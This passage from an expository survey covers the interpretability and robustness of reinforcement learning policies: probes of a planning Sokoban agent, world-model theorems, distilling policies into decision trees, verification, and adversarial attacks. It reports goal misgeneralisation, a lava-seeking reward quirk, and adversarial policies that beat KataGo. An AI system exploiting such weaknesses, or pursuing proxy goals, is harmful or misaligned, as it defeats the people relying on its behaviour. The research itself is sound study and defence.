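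Defenders of explaining policies after training can argue that the methods are improving. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have mostly used saliency maps for exploratory analysis, and develops a more systematic measure of how an agent's attention changes during training. It describes an earlier study in which the attention of PPO agents in Atari games gradually became more like human gaze as the agents' scores improved. This similarity can be measured, but an agent can look where people look and still use the information differently.

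In research on image classifiers, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that several saliency methods, which rank pixels by importance, did little better than random rankings when researchers removed the pixels ranked highest and retrained the network. But such tests have weaknesses too, because their results can depend on what replaces the missing pixels and how large the altered regions are.

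A more convincing test is whether an explanation correctly predicts what the policy will do in a new situation. "The agent goes right" passed this test because it correctly predicted that the CoinRun agent would run through the permeable wall. Explanations produced after training can therefore be reliable enough to act on, but someone has to think of the right test. That requirement is a good reason to prefer readable rules for a policy that doses patients, if they perform about as well.

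## What have researchers found inside trained policies?

Researchers with access to a network's activations can test an explanation of its behaviour more strictly than by watching the policy act. They can change the activations thought to represent a concept and check whether the behaviour changes to match. The most detailed results of this kind come from a model-free agent that was found to plan in a puzzle game.

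### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and can make the level unsolvable. Researchers often use Sokoban to test planning because a careless early move can lose the game much later.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a DRC agent, a type that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent is a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board and carries them over to the next move. The agent had 250 million steps of model-free training and no component for predicting the results of its moves. Yet it behaved like a planner in some ways. For example, it solved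 more levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps before its first move.

A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the behaviour as planning only if the agent formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and chose its moves accordingly. They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of the direction from which it will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

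To look for these concepts, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations. For each square, a probe takes the 32 numbers in one layer, calculates a weighted sum for each of the five possible answers and picks the answer with the highest sum, so it has only 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 recorded episodes, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

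A probe can succeed by computing the answer itself instead of decoding it from the network. A probe with 160 weights can't compute much, and Bush and colleagues also trained baseline probes on the raw board, which did far worse than the probes trained on the network's activations. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline probes considerably but made little difference to the others, so the network apparently stores information about what will happen at each square in the activations for that square.

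The probes' outputs for a whole board form a map of arrows, which mostly joined into routes from boxes to targets. As the network computed, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first marked a short, blocked route and then changed to a longer one. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows' predictions of its later moves steadily improved.

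### Changing the plan

Much of this description of how plans form rests on examples that Bush and colleagues selected. Their interventions are stronger evidence. Adding a probe's weights for "never" to the activations at a square shifts them so that the network represents the agent as never going there. The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

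They tried this on 200 levels in which the agent itself had two routes, and on 200 in which it could push a box along two routes. As a control, they added weights of similar size from untrained probes:

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
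| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded surprisingly often, but their results for the agent's route had standard deviations above 30 percentage points across probes, compared with 2 points or less for the trained probes. Random interference sometimes sends the agent the long way round by chance, while the trained probes do so reliably.

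"Model-free" therefore describes how this agent was trained, but not everything its network does. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network. They leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. The DRC design makes learning to plan easier than usual, because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and the network runs several rounds of computation before each move.

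### How the weights build a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how a DRC network's weights produce such plans. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers per square, and each of these numbers is called a channel. The researchers inspected all 96 channels. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, the activations directly represent planned moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Another 16 channels mark objects or pass on the next move, and the researchers found no recognisable pattern in the other 21.

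When a "box right" channel is active at one square, the weights that connect neighbouring squares activate the same channel one square further to the right, which extends the route. Other weights extend the route around corners, and a similar process works backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights spread back along a route until the dead end disappears. If two routes for a box remain, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The weights thus encode part of a transition model, namely that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right.

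To measure how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information those channels carried over from the previous step. This cut the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels cut the solve rate by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly selected path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The path channels evidently carry most of the long-term plan. But the test doesn't show that they explain all of the agent's other behavior, and the researchers describe their account as partial.

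They also tried to change the agent's actions by editing channels directly. For channels that represent box movements, this worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movements, it worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using probes. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so a probe can predict behaviour well without identifying what causes it. The scores for the agent's movements are low partly because those channels only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box.

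The researchers also used this account of the weights to change what the network could do. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, where routes are fairly short. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found a mismatch between the reward and what the network had learned. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but the path channels don't represent the length of a route. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that one connects the box to the target first. They used this to make the agent take a longer route. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it resembles goal misgeneralisation because the agent follows a criterion that merely coincided with the reward in training. The main mechanisms also appeared in four networks trained from other random seeds.

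### Rules in a value function

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) used PPO to train an agent on a richer game, Craftax-Classic, which has 22 achievements and is simpler than the full Craftax. They edited single features of a scene and measured how the critic's prediction of future reward changed, instead of probing activations.

A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe. If the critic had just associated diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would raise its prediction whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. The researchers made four versions of each scene, with the diamond, the pickaxe, both, or neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.6% of scenes, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, it valued the version with both most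 highly in 87.7% of scenes.

These tests show that the critic has learned rules of the game that nobody programmed into it. Naderi and colleagues go further and conclude that it contains a world model. The tests don't establish this, because any accurate predictor of reward would have to value a diamond more when the agent can collect it. They also don't show that anyone could use the critic to predict the next state.

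The critic also helped explain why the agent often walked into lava, which is how it ended 69% of 10,000 test episodes. Just before this happened, the critic's prediction was negative in 72% of cases, and the agent was nearly always low on food, water or energy. Losing a unit of health gives a reward of −0.1, and regaining it gives 0.1. If the agent regains it ten steps later, with a discount of 0.99, the two rewards add up to −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.904, or about −0.01. Walking into lava ended the episode without any penalty. When the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped doing this and did better on the two hardest achievements.

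### Recovering transition probabilities from behaviour

All these methods require someone to guess which concepts to look for. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead proved that if an agent is general enough, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone.

Their agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as well as the state and chooses actions to achieve the goal. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random.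 The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other.

Suppose, for example, that the cleaning robot accepts such goals and a caretaker frees it whenever it gets stuck. Someone who wants to know how likely the left branch is to trap it can offer it a bet. The robot must turn left at the fork 20 times, and it can win either by getting stuck at most r times or by getting stuck more than r times. Its first action must commit it to one of these outcomes, for instance by moving forward for "at most" and backward for "more than".

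The true probability of getting stuck on each left turn is 0.05, so the robot has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing all 20 turns without getting stuck. A capable robot therefore bets that it will get stuck "more than" r times if r is 0. It has a 74% chance of getting stuck at most once, so it bets on "at most" if r is 1. An observer can infer from this switch alone that each left turn has between about a 3% and 8% chance of trapping the robot. Bets on more turns would narrow the range.

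An agent that isn't optimal may switch too early or too late, so its choices reveal less. If p is the true probability of a transition and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an optimal agent (δ = 0), a probability of 0.5 and a goal depth of 51, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. With a failure rate of 0.5, this limit rises only to 0.14. Reducing it to 0.01 for the optimal agent would take a goal depth of 5,001.

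The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the true probability is 0.01, the error for the same optimal agent at depth 51 is guaranteed only to be at most 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore pursue fairly long goals very well without anyone being able to tell from its behaviour whether a 1% hazard exists.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

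### What agents with simpler goals reveal

The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its first action must achieve, nobody can infer anything about the size of a transition probability from its policy. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing the probability that it will.

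Most policies trained for games and robots pursue a single reward over many steps, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information an optimal policy of this kind provides about its environment. If every possible environment with n states and m actions is equally likely at first, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly n log₂ m bits.

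With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, just enough to list the policy's action in each state. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. In the corridor, someone who knows the rewards, the discount of 0.9 and the dry route can infer from a left turn only that the wet route succeeds at least 90% of the time. These figures concern what can be inferred from the policy's actions, but its network may contain more information, as the Sokoban agent's does.

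### Randomness, hidden states and gaps in competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5. The guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's. For an optimal agent, a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 51, the error limit is 0.18 instead of 0.1.

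The theorem also holds for agents that see only part of the state, even if every state looks the same to them. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains it by the goals, which have no time limit and refer to true states that the agent may be unable to see. After its opening bet, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has made all the attempts, so it needs the transition probability only to choose the bet. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities.

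That second case is more relevant to a robot with a camera. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that an agent that predicts its observations well on average must have a memory that separates pasts with clearly different futures. A robot among identical-looking doors that lead to different places therefore needs memory to tell them apart. But its policy need not reveal the transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations.

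Another difficulty is that the original theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces* (2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues showed that, for any chosen failure rate below 1, a suboptimal policy with no memory or randomness will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time. At depth 100, their error bound is 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem.

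Certifying a transition, however, requires a reliable independent estimate of its true probability. The method can therefore check what an agent has learned about a familiar environment, but it can't reveal the dynamics of an unfamiliar one. The agents Lu and colleagues tested also planned with a model estimated from data, so it is less surprising that their behaviour revealed such a model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This is true if "model-free" means that the agent never acquires a model, but their theorem doesn't rule out model-free training producing a general agent. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the information recoverable from its policy to plan.

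Recovering a model also wouldn't make the policy readable. An environment with only 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. At 50 bets for each combination, an observer would have to offer the agent 100,000 bets, and the result would be a table of probabilities. For a robot that sees through a camera, the observer wouldn't have a list of states to ask about.

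### Attempts on larger robot policies

In 2026, several groups applied probes and interventions to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers changed a robot's speed and height by altering activations, but calls the area "significantly underexplored". *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) uses linear probes on one such model, π0.5, to monitor the robot while it works.

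These models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, so they are better evidence about large networks in general than about model-free reinforcement learning. Studies of them also confirm that decoding a concept isn't enough to explain behaviour. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites studies in which robots completed tasks without a general understanding of them. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could decode grounding, the link between the instruction and the scene, with over 99% success, but the fault was in the later part of the network that produces the actions. An engineer who relied on the probes alone would have missed it.

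## Can the network be replaced by a policy people can read?

Explaining a trained network takes a lot of work and may still leave parts of it unexplained, as with the Sokoban agents. For some tasks, engineers can avoid this work by using a policy that people can read, usually a decision tree or a short program. They can train a network and have a tree imitate it, or train the tree directly.

### A tree that balances a pole

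Cart-pole is a standard test task in which a cart on a track has to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It pushes the cart left or right 50 times a second. The episode fails if the pole tilts more than 12° or the cart leaves the track. A decision tree for this task might look like this:

```
Is the pole tilted more than 2° to the left?
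├─ yes: push left
└─ no: Is it tilted more than 2° to the right?
   ├─ yes: push right
   └─ no: Is it rotating to the left?
      ├─ yes: push left
      └─ no: push right
```

This tree has seven nodes, three with questions and four with actions. If the pole tilts 1° to the right but is rotating to the left, the answers are no, no and yes, so the policy pushes left. The tree also shows that the policy doesn't use the cart's position, so an engineer can tell before running any episodes that the cart might drift off the track.

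### Copying a trained network

The best-known method for turning a network into a tree is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works as follows:

1. The trained network plays some episodes, and VIPER records each state and the action the network chose.
2. VIPER fits a tree to these examples, giving more weight to states where a mistake would be costly.
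3. The new tree plays some episodes. Its mistakes take it to states that the network would have avoided, and VIPER records what the network would do there.
4. VIPER adds these examples to the old ones and returns to step 2. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree.

Without the third step, the tree would not learn to recover from its own mistakes. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that trees and other simple policies did worse when they learned only from the network's episodes.

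The weight of a state is the difference between the network's values for the best and the worst action. At the fork in the corridor, these values are 0.95 and 0.9, so the weight is 0.05. At a junction where the wrong turn leads down a flight of stairs, they might be 0.95 and 0, so the weight would be 0.95 and VIPER would pick examples from that junction 19 times as often as examples from the fork.

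The weights make the trees much smaller. Bastani and colleagues copied a network that won every point in the Atari game Pong. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the image, and needed 769 nodes to match the network's perfect score. Without the weights, it needed 7,967. In a version of cart-pole, a tree with a single question got a perfect score. But for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189).

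*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that VIPER's trees are not the smallest that could perform as well. VIPER also has to keep querying the network. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) avoid this in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* by learning a simple policy from stored experience, with more weight on the decisions that matter. In their example, a trader's choice between buying and waiting usually makes little difference, but most of the profit comes during a few large price movements.

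### Training the tree itself

A small decision tree may be unable to copy what a network does. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly with PPO.

Trees are difficult to train this way because their tests have yes-or-no answers. Suppose a node tests whether the pole's angular velocity is above −0.8, and the current value is −0.5. Moving the threshold to −0.79 changes neither the answer nor the action, so the gradient is zero. It stays zero until the threshold reaches −0.5, where the answer flips. The gradient therefore doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The choice of which variable to test can't change gradually either.

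An older solution is a soft tree, which replaces each answer with a probability. Soft trees are trainable but hard to read, because each question usually combines several numbers. In one cart-pole example, a SYMPOL tree first asked whether the pole's velocity was at most −0.8, while a soft tree began with a weighted sum of all four observations. Converting soft trees into ordinary ones after training reduced their average cart-pole score from 500 to 128.

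SYMPOL uses yes-or-no answers to choose actions and gradual ones to calculate the gradient. In the example above, the observed value is 0.3 above the threshold. The logistic function turns this into 0.574, which SYMPOL rounds to 1, meaning "yes". For the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the logistic function, about 0.24. It handles the choice of which number to ask about in a similar way. The gradient is only approximate, but the policy is an ordinary tree throughout training, so nothing is lost by converting it at the end. The critic can remain a neural network because the finished policy doesn't use it.

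Changing a question near the top of the tree can change the policy's actions in many states at once, so SYMPOL increases the batch size during training to make the gradient steadier. Without the increase, its average return in one task fell from 94 to −1,819.

Marton and colleagues compared average returns on five control tasks. Apart from cart-pole, these were swinging up a two-part arm (acrobot), landing a spacecraft, driving a weak car out of a valley, and swinging up a pendulum. The distilled trees copied a network and could ask up to eight questions per decision:

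| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Distilled tree | Nodes, SYMPOL | Nodes, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 39 | 315 |
| Acrobot | −72 | −80 | −75 | 79 | 173 |
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −150 | 55 | 270 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 96 | 23 | 312 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | 56 | 388 |

SYMPOL's trees performed as well as the network, or nearly as well, on three tasks, but they fell short of 200, the usual threshold for success, on the lunar lander task. They did better in small grid worlds, where questions such as "is there lava ahead?" suit a tree. In one of these, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network 0.760.

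Marton and colleagues also found a case of goal misgeneralisation by reading a tree. In a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner, the agent had learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. The tree contained nothing about finding the goal. As the researchers expected, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. After they retrained it with random positions, it succeeded.

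### Programs and larger tasks

A short program can also do calculations, such as predicting where a ball will be. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote game controllers in Python and revised them after each episode. An early Pong controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, often arrived too late, and scored −8. Anyone who can read Python can follow the language model's revision, which aimed the paddle at where the ball would be five frames later and made it follow that target more closely. The controller scored +18 in the next episode.

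The best programs beat PPO on three of six Atari games, although PPO had trained for 20 million steps and most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000. The comparison uses the best episode in each run, so it doesn't show how reliably the programs play. In a simulated humanoid task, the method produced a controller that collected reward for keeping the humanoid upright but typically left it slightly behind its starting point.

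Designers also limit what programs can express to keep them readable. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) caps the depth of its programs at four, although deeper ones would be more capable. *DiPRL* (2026) uses a language with only if-else rules, and acknowledges that its method may produce a worse policy if the best one needs a loop.

To see how the trade-off between readability and performance varies by task, Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks. They wrote each policy as plain Python and used its size and running time as rough measures of how hard it would be to read. No type was best on every task. A tree offered the best balance of readability and performance in Pong, and a small network did so for the lunar lander. The running time of a good policy depended most on the number of inputs. Fairly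 readable policies could solve Pong, which has 20 inputs, and the half-cheetah, which has 17, but none of the simpler policies solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180.

### Did walking need a network at all?

Some of the networks may never have been necessary. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained linear policies on six simulated locomotion tasks. A linear policy sets each motor's torque to a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. For a one-legged hopper with 11 readings and three motors, the whole policy consists of 36 numbers.

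On five of the tasks, the linear policies reached between 86% and 99% of the best published network scores, and on the sixth they scored much higher than the network. On the humanoid task, they scored 6,440 and the network scored 6,482. Slightly more complex policies, which first passed the readings through random sine waves, beat the networks on five of the six tasks.

The linear policies walked well from their usual starting position but fell after small pushes. The networks were just as fragile, and Rajeswaran and colleagues blamed the narrow range of starting positions in training. When they trained a two-legged walker to get up from the ground as well as walk, the linear policy learned to do both but walked less efficiently than a network.

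This was strong evidence that good scores on those benchmarks did not require a deep network, but it is weaker evidence about current robots. The network scores date from early 2017, and newer algorithms have done considerably better on some of these tasks. The benchmark robots also walked on flat ground and received their joint angles and velocities directly, whereas ANYmal needed a map of the terrain to climb stairs. A linear policy is simple, but it is not easy to read, because every torque depends on all the readings.

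The result doesn't extend to raw images. An Atari agent typically receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. In a weighted sum, a pixel's effect doesn't depend on its neighbours, so a linear policy couldn't recognise an enemy by its shape. The readable Atari policies of Bastani, Kohler, Ahmed and their colleagues all avoid this problem by using the positions of objects as input instead of pixels. If a network finds the objects, that network is still opaque, and the readable policy bases its actions on any mistakes the network makes.

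These readable policies are even less able to handle language. A language model can write a readable controller for Pong, but a tree of yes-or-no questions couldn't replace the language model itself, which interprets text and chooses the next word.

### Readable only in form

Critics object that a policy written as a tree may still be hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point about VIPER, arguing that a computer can always list the rules behind an action, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Kohler and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

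The problem is worse when the inputs have no names. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to compress Atari images into 16 features and then fits a tree to them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) uses a similar method and produces a formula for Ms. Pac-Man that begins 7.37 + 0.000277x₂ − 0.000194x₄. Although the arithmetic is simple, nobody can tell from the formula whether the agent is avoiding a ghost.

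Explaining a single action requires following only one path through the tree. If VIPER's 769-node Pong tree were evenly balanced, each decision would take about nine questions, and a balanced 9,757-node tree would take about 12 or 13. This helps someone investigating an accident, but not someone who wants to know what the policy will do in every situation. Pruning makes the tree smaller, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports that some pruning doesn't reduce reward, although heavier pruning does. With either approach, if the features are unnamed, someone still has to find out what each one represents, which again means probing the network.

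There is little evidence on whether people understand these policies better. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations or networks, but those studies were about classifiers, not agents. Qian and colleagues asked participants to work out an agent's next action from its readable policy. This tests whether people can follow the rules, but not whether they would notice that a rule is wrong. The clearest examples of people correcting a policy come from researchers working on their own trees.

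### Proofs about trees

Even a tree that is too large to read can be easier to check by computer than a network. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of states and gives the same action everywhere in it. A verifier can start with a box containing all starting states, split it at the tree's decision boundaries, and calculate which states each piece leads to next. If no piece ever reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe from every starting state. Networks are harder to check this way because the boundaries between their actions don't line up with such boxes.

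Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check a 31-node tree, copied from a network, that had played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests. The solver found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't fail in this case, so the copying had apparently introduced the mistake. They added one question at the top of the tree and proved in under five seconds that the corrected policy never loses. They also measured how far the inputs of a policy for the real Pong could change without changing its action. This took less than three seconds per state for a 769-node tree. For a network, with the tools of 2018, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and more than an hour for a fifth.

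*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to improve the policy. When the verifier finds that a tree may reach an unsafe state, it traces the path back several steps. Half of the new training episodes then start from these earlier states, and the verifier checks the retrained tree.

On the mountain car task, the aim was to prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. None of the 12 original trees passed. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 VESPA runs had produced a proof, compared with 46 when the extra training used ordinary starting positions. Average return also rose from 84 to 92.

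Cart-pole was harder. VESPA raised the average number of steps it could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, a little under two seconds of balancing. The average return fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the extra training stopped at 200 steps while the test episodes ran to 500.

König and colleagues also showed that high scores don't guarantee safety. They selected six policies with nearly perfect cart-pole returns, three of them VIPER trees, and couldn't prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One VIPER tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a one in 8,000 chance of finding such a failure.

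A policy that the verifier fails to prove safe may still be safe, because the verifier slightly overestimates which states a policy can reach. The verifier also needs equations for how the cart and pole move. Cart-pole has only four state variables, yet the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs on the task and never completed a proof for all 200 steps.

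## Why do high-scoring policies fail on unusual inputs?

The VIPER tree dropped its pole from 12 of 100 million random starts, yet its average return was nearly perfect. Training does little to remove a failure that rare, because expected return weights each situation by how often the agent encounters it.

### Rare disasters barely change the average

Suppose two policies for the cleaning robot differ only in how they pass a stairwell. The fast policy earns a return of 1 in almost every episode, but once in 10,000 episodes the robot falls down the stairs, for a return of −100. The careful policy keeps well away from the stairs, never falls and always earns 0.98. Their expected returns are:

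Fast: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−100) = 0.9899

Careful: 0.98

An algorithm that maximises expected return selects the fast policy. The designer can increase the penalty for falling, but the careful policy has the higher expected return only if the penalty is more than 199 times the return from a successful run. Even then, the algorithm may be slow to learn about the stairs, because only about one in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contains a fall, and in the others the fast policy looks better.

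A failure that happens about once in 10,000 runs still matters when many robots use the policy. A fleet that makes 100,000 runs a day would have about ten falls a day.

The ranking also depends on how common the hazard is. In a building where the robot meets it ten times as often, the fast policy earns only 0.899 on average and the careful one is better, although neither policy has changed. Someone who worked out which furniture arrangement causes the fall could make the fast policy earn −100 every time. A policy's worst case is its lowest return over some set of situations. Here it is −100 for the fast policy and 0.98 for the careful one, a difference that can't be seen from their expected returns.

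### One mistake leads to the next

A policy works in a closed loop, where each action affects what it observes next, so a wrong action can take it to states it never encountered in training. An image classifier that mislabels a photograph doesn't change which photograph it receives next.

Suppose a robot makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps in familiar states, and each mistake leads to unfamiliar states from which it can't recover. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and on average it spends about 37% of the episode in unfamiliar states. Someone who tested the policy only on familiar states would measure a 0.1% error rate and expect a far more reliable robot.

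Reinforcement learning has some protection against failure on unusual inputs, because the agent trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. But as the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes and gets less practice at recovering from them. The simulated walkers of Rajeswaran and colleagues, which fell after small pushes, had a similar gap in their training.

These failures differ from goal misgeneralisation, because a walker that has fallen over isn't pursuing any goal competently.

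### Inputs chosen to cause failure

Researchers first studied deliberately harmful inputs in image classifiers, where perturbations too small for people to notice can change the predicted label. In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues showed that such adversarial perturbations also work on policies that play Atari games.

A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose an Atari agent's preference for "left" over "right" is a weighted sum of the 28,224 numbers it receives, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise raises or lowers each number by 0.01, most of the effects cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.017. If an attacker raises the numbers with positive weights by 0.01 and lowers the others by the same amount, the effects add up and the sum changes by 2.8. The attacker's change is 168 times as effective as noise of the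 same size, so a policy can pass any number of tests with random noise and still be easy to attack. For small changes, real policies often behave roughly like weighted sums, and an attacker can use the gradient to find which numbers to raise and which to lower.

An adversarial policy can make another policy fail just by acting in the same environment, without direct control over what that policy observes. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversarial policies against simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play to wrestle or to run past each other. The adversaries often won without doing anything that looked like fighting or blocking. In one game, the adversary collapsed in a heap and the runner fell over too, although the adversary hadn't touched it. The runner did much better against this adversary when the researchers hid the adversary's position from it.

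These humanoids weren't very capable, so a more skilled policy might not have had such weaknesses. Go was a good game for testing this because the best programs play far better than any person.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually 19 × 19, to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo is a free program that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the rules to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move.

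In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights. Because the adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against the strongest network, the researchers first matched it with early, weaker versions of KataGo.

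The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues added a fixed rule that prevented this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against the corrected program, and it exploited an unrelated weakness. KataGo badly misjudged whether certain large, ring-shaped groups of its own stones were safe.

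This adversary won 97% of games against the original 2022 network at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. They estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and a later estimate is 10%. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. KataGo's predicted chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the stones.

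A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go to compute the position each move leads to, so a missing model can't explain this failure. But the search can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, and where it stops, it relies on the network's estimate of who is winning. If the network wrongly rates a doomed group as safe, most of the lines the search examines will appear to confirm that rating.

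More search reduced the adversary's win rate, to 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, in 50 games each. However, a single move at ten million visits takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The result also shows that ordinary use can reveal little about a policy's worst-case behaviour. Professionals and amateurs had played and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. The 97% figure is KataGo's failure rate against an opponent trained only to beat it, so it doesn't estimate how often KataGo fails in ordinary games.

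### Three attempts at a defence

People easily learn to avoid this mistake, so it seemed likely that KataGo could too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by playing each defended network against existing adversaries, then training new adversaries against it.

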